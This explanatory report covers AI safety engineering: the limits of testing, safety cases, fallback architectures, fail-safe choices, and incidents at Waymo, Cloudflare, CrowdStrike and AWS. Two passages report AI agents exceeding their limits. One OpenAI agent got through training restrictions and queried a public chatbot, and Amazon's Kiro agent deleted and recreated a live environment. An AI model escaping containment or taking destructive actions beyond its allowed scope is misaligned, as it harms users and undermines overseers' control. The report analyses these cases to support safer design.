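Planners can know a hazard without forecasting it exactly. The Dutch planners misjudged some water levels, but they knew the danger was water and roughly where it would flow. The delivery firm knows its robots' software will stop working some day, and it can plan for that. Wrong outputs are harder to plan for, because the clinic cannot list every way its software might produce a bad treatment plan, and an update may introduce new ones.

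High ground and dikes keep a flood in one valley, but software has no such boundary unless somebody builds one. A faulty update from the clinic's supplier could reach all 200 of the supplier's customers within an hour. The firm's robots are a partial exception, because a faulty robot can only run into people in its own city, although the same fault may affect robots in other cities.

Warning time on the Maas was short but useful. Rijkswaterstaat sent its first notice of possible high water on 12 July, and DutchNews.nl's *Maas river keeps rising, death toll increases in Germany, Belgium* (2021) reported three days later that the river would reach five metres above normal that evening. The authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people, all of whom could later return home. An AI outage, by contrast, can start without notice, and people may not learn that an AI's output was wrong until it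 has caused harm.

Whether the loss is recoverable depends on what the system does. An outage at the delivery firm is closest to a flood in this respect. The firm can decide in advance that its few human couriers will carry medicines while other parcels wait. This is a small infrastructure trolley problem, but the firm can tell customers about the rule beforehand and refund those who wait. The clinic can also plan for an outage by deciding which patients can safely be treated later. It cannot plan this way for wrong outputs, because a harmful dose of radiation is not an acceptable loss for any patient.

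## How far testing and assurance can prevent AI failures

The clinic cannot accept a harmful dose for any patient, so it has to prevent bad plans and needs to know how rare it can make them. Commercial aviation shows how far prevention can go. Its regulators want a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire working life of an aircraft type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 100 million to a billion flights, which means no more than about one such failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

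### How engineers make failures this rare

Engineers start by listing hazards, asking what would happen if each of the system's outputs were late, wrong or missing. Then they change the design. If fire is a hazard, for example, they remove fuel and ignition sources where they can and add a suppression system where they can't. The suppression system may also fail, so they add that failure to the list of hazards. They also keep safety-critical parts small and separate from the rest of the system.

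Next they write requirements for what the system must do and a specification of how it will do it. They check that the specification meets the requirements, that the finished system meets the specification, and that anything left over, such as the unused part of a software library, does no harm.

Engineers add a safety margin where they can. A bridge that holds twice the expected load will almost certainly hold the expected one. Littlewood and Strigini note that this reasoning works only if engineers can identify the stress and the structure responds to it smoothly.

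Finally, engineers set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on tests, calculations or inspections. Regulators and other independent reviewers can look for the weakest step. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report that the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. They warn against "paper safety", in which people write the case only to approve a decision they have already made.

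Nuclear plants also protect the reactor in layers. One system runs the plant, another intervenes if conditions drift towards a limit, and a third shuts the reactor down. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target, and the other two reduce how often it has to act. At Sizewell B, a British plant, the target for the protection system was at most one failure in ten million demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that the target for a later British design was one in a billion. They found this discouraging because nobody had become correspondingly better at showing that a system meets such a target.

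### What clean tests can show

It might seem simpler to just test the system very thoroughly. Suppose an AI passes n independent tests without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each use, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were any higher, the tests would have had a more than 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure.

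| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

So 10,000 clean tests are compatible with up to 300 failures a day. That is an upper bound, and the tests alone can't show whether the real number is 300 or zero. If the clinic's supplier has 200 customers who each make ten plans a day, the same 10,000 tests are compatible with up to three bad plans in a five-day week. The supplier also needs someone who can recognise a bad plan to check every test, or the count of clean tests means little.

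Two papers published in 1993 calculated how much testing it would take to show that aircraft software is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a program has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, there is about a 50% chance that it will run for as long again without failing. A 50% chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

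Fixing bugs as they are found doesn't remove the limits of testing. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply carry over their confidence from the old version.

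Aircraft makers overcome this barrier because they have evidence about their software beyond its test results. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers have examined the design and are 95 percent confident that it contains no faults. If the software then passes its tests without failure, they can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as many hours as they tested it. For a new aircraft type that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 failure-free hours of testing are therefore enough to begin service, and a failure-free first year supports the claim for the second.

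Researchers disagree about how much confidence the design work justifies. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that a developer's good record seldom supports such a strong starting belief, and in 2011 they still found little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work. The safety record of airliners suggests that something in the process works, but most of that record accumulated after regulators had approved the aircraft.

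### Why learned components resist this

Preventing faults through design depends on engineers being able to explain why each part behaves as it does, and nobody can yet do this well enough for a large machine-learned model. Its behaviour comes from training, in which developers adjust millions or billions of numbers until the outputs on the training examples are good. The developers hope the model will also handle similar cases correctly, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method that guarantees this. They conclude that preventing faults cannot be the main safety strategy for AI components, and they consider proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI speculative.

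AI tasks are also hard to specify. An engineer can state exactly when a valve should open, but not which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. Safety margins also work less well for learned models, because a small change in input may cause a large change in output. Researchers have completely changed a classifier's answer by altering images too slightly for a person to notice.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown, so it never determined where she was heading. Developers now use better methods to combine sensor readings, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

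### When the inputs change

The 3/n bound holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use, so it no longer applies if those cases change. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

Suppose the clinic's software passes 10,000 tests, none of which involves a patient with a metal hip. The clinic then starts treating such patients, who make up 1 percent of its cases, and the software gets half of their plans wrong. Its overall failure rate is now 1 in 200, about 17 times the bound. The bound was calculated correctly, but it applied only to patients like those in the tests.

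Inputs can also change because staff begin to trust the software with harder cases, or because an attacker looks for inputs that make it fail. An update from the supplier also makes earlier test results a weaker guide, even if the patients stay the same, because the tests were run on the old version.

Testing is especially likely to miss failures in general-purpose AI, since users keep finding new tasks for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company paused access.

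### What prevention achieves now

Developers can prove some properties of small learned components. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (last revised June 2025), methods that guarantee a small change to the input won't flip a model's output work for relatively simple systems, but not for a self-driving car's object detector. Researchers have also verified some properties of lane-detection software, which does a task that conventional programs can do too. But a proof that small changes don't alter the answer doesn't show that the answer was right. As Littlewood and Strigini noted, a proof also applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

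Operating restrictions usually achieve more than testing, by keeping the AI out of situations where engineers can't vouch for it. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over at the boundary, so the safety claim doesn't depend on how well the AI flies inside the block. Similarly, a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

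Confining a vehicle to a fenced track makes it less useful, because most passengers don't live near one. Someone also has to make sure that the system stays within its limits. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence systems, restricts its main safety claim to a system "operating within its defined scope", so the claim no longer applies once the system leaves that scope.

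OpenAI has applied a restriction of this kind to training. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the responsible approach for now is to train its most capable ("frontier") models without live internet access. It has its strongest models try to break out, to test whether the barriers hold. This precaution is sensible because in September one of its agents had got through a gap in earlier restrictions and queried a public chatbot, as thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

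AI developers have also begun to borrow the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review process. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. OpenAI has since proposed that companies also demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass set capability limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και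 δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Feakins and colleagues had criticised earlier safety cases for frontier AI because they mostly argued that a finished model was safe to release since tests had found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers also test engines, for example against bird strikes, but they base their claim of safety on decisions they made throughout the design. OpenAI's guidelines meet part of this criticism, because they start the safety case during training and require an independent challenge to it. But they can't make up for the lack of understanding of how the model works, so the safety case still has to rely on tests, monitoring and containment. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

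### Why prevention is still worth the effort

Prevention can still help, because a developer can lower a failure rate without being able to prove how low it is. If the true rate falls from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100,000, a service used a million times a day has 270 fewer daily failures, provided that people don't start using it for riskier things. Even a moderate failure rate can be an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

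Fewer failures also make the other defences easier to tolerate. A simple emergency brake on a self-driving car may be reliable, but passengers would not accept one that activated every few minutes. If the main system makes fewer mistakes, the brake has to act less often.

Testing is enough for some functions. If the delivery firm can tolerate one parcel in 1,000 going to the wrong door, 3,000 deliveries without an error support the claim that the system meets that limit, as long as they resemble future deliveries. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing against their one-in-a-billion target takes over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that handles one input a month. They cautioned that each test usually takes longer on a slow system. If a function has few enough possible inputs, testers can try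 them all. For example, if a robot's speed limit depends only on which of 50 zones it is in, the hour of the day and ten kinds of weather, there are 12,000 combinations. Testers who check every combination don't need statistics to estimate how often the limit will be wrong.

Designers can choose functions they will be able to test. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argued for this in life-critical computer systems generally. Relatedly, Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, and they contrasted nuclear protection software, which can in principle be a few lines long, with the large, complex systems of air traffic control.

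The clinic's supplier can't show that the chance of a dangerous failure in its planning software is as low as one in a billion, but it can write the automatic dose check as a separate, short conventional program. This program compares each organ's planned dose with a limit set by physicians. Engineers can specify it, read it and test it with doses just below and just above each limit. It will still pass a plan that gives the tumour too little radiation if every organ is within its limit, so the physician has to check for underdosing herself.

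## When stopping is safe and when it is not

When the automatic dose check rejects a plan, the clinic postpones treatment until someone makes a better plan. A wait of a few hours usually does no harm, so postponing is a safe state for the clinic, just as standing still is for Westinghouse's train. Other AI-dependent systems have no safe state, or have one that stays safe only for a while.

### Handing over to something simpler

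To reach a safe state automatically, a system needs a monitor that detects faults and unfamiliar situations, and a switch that takes control away from the AI when the monitor detects one. A simple backup component then either does the job in a more basic way or stops the system. Engineers try to keep the monitor, switch and backup simple enough to verify, because the system's safety depends on them.

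*Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) set out a general version of this arrangement, now known as the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple, highly reliable one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that engineers can prove correct and a faster one that is too complex to prove correct. A small verified program lets the fast sorter reorder the items but not add, delete or change them, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast sorter misses its deadline, the slow one sorts the list, so the final list is correct whatever is wrong with the fast sorter.

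Most AI outputs are harder to check than a sorted list. Sha points out that engineers often can't tell whether a command from a complex controller is correct. The monitor can instead check whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the command, which is easier. It rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows the rest. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software is new and complex. The backup uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the backup can handle.

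The switch also has to happen in time. Sha lists timeliness among the properties that engineers must verify, and for a system like this it amounts to the following condition:

time to detect + time to switch < time until the simple component can no longer recover the system

Suppose one of the delivery firm's robots is 2 metres from the kerb and heading into the road at 2 metres a second. Its simple component is a brake that takes 2 metres a second off its speed every second, so it needs 1 metre to stop. It covers the other metre in half a second, so the monitor and the switch together must take less than that. If the robot moves at 1 metre a second, it needs only 0.25 metres to stop, and the monitor and the switch have 1.75 seconds.

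This rules out some monitors. *Safety* describes one that tests whether the model gives the same answer to slightly altered versions of an input. If the answers differ, the system can hand over to a backup or a person. The test often takes as much computing as several thousand runs of the model. If one run takes a hundredth of a second, 3,000 runs take half a minute. The clinic can wait that long, but the robot can't.

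### Closed, open, stale or operational

Designers must also choose what the system does once the AI is no longer in control. A system that fails closed refuses service, while one that fails open continues without the missing check. A system that fails stale keeps using the last good data, and one that fails operational continues at a reduced level by simpler means.

Suppose a bank uses an AI filter to block fraudulent payments, and the filter breaks down for an hour. In that hour customers and thieves attempt 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Each fraud that gets through costs $200, and each genuine payment that the bank refuses costs it $2 in lost fees and goodwill. The results might look like this:

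| Choice | What the bank does | Genuine payments refused | Frauds accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Refuses every payment | 99,900 | 0 | $199,800 |
| Fail open | Accepts every payment | 0 | 100 | $20,000 |
| Fail stale | Uses the last risk score for each card | 500 | 40 | $9,000 |
| Fail operational | Refuses only large payments to new recipients | 3,000 | 30 | $12,000 |

Failing closed costs ten times as much as failing open here, even though it looks like the cautious choice. But if thieves learn that the filter is down and attempt ten times as many frauds, failing open costs $200,000, about the same as failing closed.

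Failing stale does the least harm in the first hour, because thieves have stolen few cards since the filter last scored them. The harm grows every day, and the bank may not notice because payments keep going through. Failing operational avoids this only if somebody wrote the simple rules beforehand and kept them up to date.

The bank could still accept small purchases while the filter is down, since refusing them might leave someone without medicine or petrol. It could hold large transfers until the filter works again, because a delay is usually easier to put right than a theft.

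### When pulling over does the harm

Self-driving cars usually fail closed, by stopping. The industry calls the safe state a "minimal risk condition". But the risk depends greatly on whether the car stops in a parking space, in a traffic lane or in the middle of a junction.

Moving to a safer stopping place can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In the widely reported account, the taxi stopped after hitting her, then tried to pull over to the side of the road while she was underneath it. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that regulators then revoked Cruise's permit and the company eventually ceased operations.

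Pulling over is normally safer than waiting in traffic. If that account is right, the place where the taxi was trying to stop was safe enough, but moving towards it injured her further. A fallback that relies on the AI's picture of its surroundings also inherits the AI's mistakes. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one.

Cruise's cars had also been stopping unexpectedly in the street. These incidents lasted from minutes to hours, according to slides from the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023).

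### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car also requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the reply before going. This is a sensible precaution for one car at one broken light.

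Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars waiting at dark junctions. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of the junction and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

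Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not go on without help, an average of nearly two for each of the 829 cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly report this as more than 1,500 cars. Over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo says the count includes some ordinary traffic delays.

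The cars all depended on the same group of people. KQED reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars. Suppose that all 70 are on duty and each answers two requests a minute, for a total of 140 a minute. Suppose also that 800 cars each reach a dark traffic light after every two minutes of driving. If they ask for help at one light in ten, they make about 40 requests a minute, and the operators can keep up. If they ask at every light, the operators would have to answer 400 requests a minute to prevent delays. At 140 a minute, each car gets an answer only about once every 5.7 minutes and spends 3.7 of those minutes standing still.

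The real queue may have been less orderly than this. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar, speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have added to the delays caused by the shortage of operators. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have to free particular cars first.

### What the stopped cars did to the city

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. A city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

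Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the dispatcher was on hold for most of it. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires robotaxi companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds, according to KQED.

These figures don't show how much of the disruption Waymo caused. The city says it is hard to separate the cars' effects from the blackout's, and that its staff were too busy to record every incident. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city found at least four.

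Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once either. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking new trips. At a city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager said the company hadn't immediately cancelled trips under way because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. Every car also needed somewhere to park or a clear route back to the depot.

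The timing condition helps explain why a stop can be safe for the car and still harm the city. A stationary car is already in its safe state, so a slow answer does not endanger it. But the traffic behind it keeps growing, and an ambulance may arrive at any moment. If the designers had counted the street as part of the system, they would have needed to limit how long a car could wait.

Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, may not meet the level of automation that requires no human to take over.

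### Why a bigger fleet needs a different safe state

Waymo's explanation supports the idea that a safe state can become unsafe as a system grows. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". It says the checks had worked in smaller outages and that it was now "refining them to match our current scale". Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, says in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

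The harm can grow faster than the fleet. Suppose that a fault stops a number of cars, n, none of them can restart, and crews can remove c cars an hour. Clearing the streets takes n/c hours, and the average car blocks the road for half of that time. The total blockage is therefore

n × n/(2c) = n²/(2c) car-hours

If crews can remove 20 cars an hour, 10 stopped cars cause 2.5 car-hours of blockage and 800 cause 16,000, so 80 times as many cars cause 6,400 times as much blockage. A company can avoid this by hiring crews as fast as it buys cars, although those crews would have little to do on most days. San Francisco had much less blockage than this because most of the stopped cars could drive on, and KQED reports only 62 manual retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks.

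A fault in Wuhan more closely matched the assumption that cars can't restart. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu, a Chinese internet company, halted because of what police called a "system malfunction". Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. Even one stopped car is an obstacle on a fast road, so stopping there was a poor safe state regardless of fleet size.

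On 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped Waymo cars in San Francisco. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports around a dozen, while The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports dozens. Some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them. A stopped car can drive away only while it has charge, so even a safe state can have a time limit.

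Shutdown also becomes more harmful when people lose their alternatives. Switching off the clinic's planning software for a week might delay only a few patients in its first year. Once the clinic depends on the software, a week-long shutdown would stop treatment for everyone, and their tumours may keep growing. A city that has replaced its buses and taxis with robotaxis can't suspend them during an evacuation without stranding people. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency planning that covers such mass dependence, along with overwhelmed remote staff and lost communications.

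### Making fewer stops, or safer ones

One response is to make the AI stop less often. After the blackout, Waymo set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. This should shorten the queue, but with fewer human checks, the company relies more on its software's judgement at dark junctions. It has some grounds for this, as its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. Waymo also claims that its cars have 88 percent fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers, but that figure mostly describes ordinary driving, not blackouts.

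The city concentrated on what happens when the cars do stop. SFMTA asked regulators to require companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with the city, and update them as they expand. This would mean re-examining whether stopping is still a safe state as the system grows. Waymo has kept growing, and by August 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

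A company can also start shutting down before it has to. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes how Waymo tracked a storm in advance, reduced its fleet, and then paused the service at around 11 a.m. as streets flooded. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere in the city. It is unknown how many would have got stuck if the whole fleet had been out, but the cars already at the depot didn't need rescuing. This approach works for a storm that forecasters can see coming, but the blackout came without warning.

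## Limiting how far one fault spreads

The cars that Waymo kept at the depot during the storm couldn't get stuck in a flooded street, whatever their software did. A company can limit the reach of a software fault in much the same way, by exposing only part of its service to it. A working formula for the harm from one fault is

harm ≈ fault rate × uses per hour × share exposed × hours until undone

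Suppose an AI service answers 10 million requests an hour, and an update makes it get 1 in 1,000 of them wrong. If the company gives the update to everyone and needs two hours to undo it, 20,000 requests go wrong. If it gives the same update to 1 percent of users first and catches the fault within an hour, 100 go wrong.

The formula counts all bad outcomes as equally harmful. It also assumes that the harm ends when somebody corrects the fault, which is roughly true of a parcel sent to the wrong address but not of a dose of radiation.

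### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small group first, compares the group's error rate with the normal one, and widens the release only if nothing looks wrong. Each stage is a test on real use, so it can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But a small stage handles few requests, so it tends to miss rare faults. In the example, the 1 percent stage handles 100,000 requests an hour:

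| Fault occurs in | Expected in the first hour at 1 percent | Chance of seeing at least one | Per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 requests | 100 | almost certain | 240,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63 percent | 2,400 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1 percent | 24 |

The company would have to hold the update at 1 percent for about 300 hours to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the rarest of these faults at least once. After full release, that fault would occur 24 times a day, which may not matter if it only delays a user by a few seconds. But the small stage gives almost no protection against a fault this rare that can kill somebody.

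Ordinary errors also make new ones harder to detect. Suppose 1 in 500 requests failed before the update. The 1 percent stage then has about 200 failures an hour, and that number typically varies by about 14 by chance. A fault that adds 100 failures an hour is noticeable at once, but one that adds 10 isn't. After 100 hours, the smaller fault has added 1,000 failures to an expected 20,000, which is well outside the normal variation of about 140. The company can therefore often find smaller faults by waiting longer, but this slows updates.

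All of this assumes the company can count the failures, but a wrong answer, unlike a crash, may leave no record. If the clinic's supplier released a faulty planning update to two of its 200 customers, and neither noticed a problem, the supplier would send it to the other 198.

### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits, or "features", it should use. Bot makers keep changing their tactics, so Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network.

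On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the access permissions on a database that helped build the file (Cloudflare, 2025). A query that had always returned one copy of each feature now returned duplicates as well. The list of features, which normally had about 60 entries, grew past 200, the fixed limit in the software that read it. Nobody had written code to handle a longer list, so the software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

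One bad file caused an outage for some customers and wrong bot scores for others, who were still on an older version of the software. That version didn't crash, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people.

An automated test first detected the trouble at 11:31, three minutes after it began, but engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24. Cloudflare was updating the database cluster in stages, which made the problem harder to diagnose. For a while some of the five-minute files were good and others were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time.

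Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06. By this timeline, the main disruption lasted about three hours, though Cloudflare later said about two hours and ten minutes.

Rolling out the database change in stages did not limit the damage, because the file the database produced went everywhere at once. To work out how far a change can spread, engineers therefore have to follow its outputs as well as the change itself. The fault also spread between products. Cloudflare's login page relied on a tool that had gone down, so many customers could not log in to change their settings.

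The second outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The company was releasing the main change in stages when engineers found that an internal testing tool could not handle it. They turned the tool off through a system that sends settings to the whole network within seconds. This triggered a coding error that had gone unnoticed for years, and about 28 percent of the company's web traffic failed for 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

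The engineers followed a standard procedure to turn off a test tool that customers never use, a change that must have seemed harmless. The company had already decided after November to roll out such changes in stages but hadn't finished the work. Only customers on the older software who also used a certain set of security rules lost service. The newer software didn't contain the error, so having two versions in use happened to limit the damage.

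### The "Fail Small" plan

Two weeks later, Cloudflare published a plan, *Code Orange* (2025), subtitled "Fail Small". Its first priority was to release changes to configuration, the settings and data that software reads, in stages. Cloudflare had long released changes to the software itself this way. Before each release, the responsible team wrote down which measurements would count as success, how the release would widen, and what to do if it went badly. Employees got the new version first, then a growing share of customers, and the system automatically rolled it back if the measurements went wrong. Configuration changes had skipped these steps because making them instantly was useful in an emergency, but Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes were "rarely necessary".

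The plan also covered what each part of the network should do when another part fails. Cloudflare identified two places where a better default would probably have spared customers the November outage. The software could have rejected the oversized file and used a valid set of defaults, though bot detection would have been slightly worse. If the bot detector still crashed, the network could have let traffic through.

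Cloudflare reported in spring 2026 that it had finished the work. Its new tool, Snapstone, bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it in stages by default. Products now keep using the last good configuration where they can, which is called failing stale. Where they can't, engineers have decided case by case whether to fail open or closed. The bot detector fails open because most website owners would presumably rather let in a few extra bots than lose all their visitors.

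Cloudflare has also started to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. It sends updates to the copy for free customers first, and a fault in that copy stays there. Releasing updates in stages can still be fast. The system that runs customers' own programs went through more than 50 releases in one week, some of which overlapped.

Cloudflare says that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible, because the bad file crashed software immediately and an automated test detected the problem within minutes. A file of the right size that slightly worsened the bot scores would be harder to catch. The claim also rests on Cloudflare's own account, which says only that "most" internal configuration changes are now rolled out in stages.

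Releasing changes to free customers first shifts risk onto them, as lowering a levee shifts it onto farmers, though they get a free service in return. They may also use the service differently from paying customers. The December fault occurred only with a particular combination of software version and security rules, so a first stage without that combination would not have revealed it.

### The CrowdStrike update

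On 19 July 2024, sixteen months before Cloudflare's first outage, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Like Cloudflare's bad file, the update was data for existing software to read, and CrowdStrike released such data less gradually than new versions of its program.

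CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, faster than Cloudflare stopped its bad files. But many crashed computers could not start up to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand, which took days. The "hours until undone" in the formula include all the time until users' machines work again, which may be long after the company has withdrawn the faulty update.

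When repair is slow, it matters more what share of machines a fault reaches. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of those machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. That would still have been a serious incident, but repair crews could have fixed the machines much sooner. An even smaller first stage would have revealed a fault that crashes machines immediately.

### Permissions as a boundary

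Staged release limits how many users receive a faulty change, while permissions limit what a faulty program or a person can do. Permissions matter especially for AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions. If the delivery firm lets an agent reroute at most 20 robots an hour in one district, a bad decision can strand 20 robots before the supervisor's hourly check. The same agent might send every robot in the city to the wrong place if it had the supervisor's login.

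A disputed outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, involved this kind of login. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times' account, which relied on four people familiar with the events. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was down for 13 hours. According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need the second person's approval that such a change normally requires. Employees told the newspaper about another outage involving a different Amazon AI tool.

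Amazon rejects much of this. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the interruption was brief, affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and led no customers to contact the company. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It also told The Decoder that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

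The two accounts agree that access permissions allowed more to be deleted than they should have, and that the damage stayed within one service in one region. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems, which makes sense whether the engineer or the agent was to blame.

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But an agent picks the steps itself, so the engineer who starts it may not expect a deletion. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but even a rare mistake can do a lot of damage if the permissions are broad.

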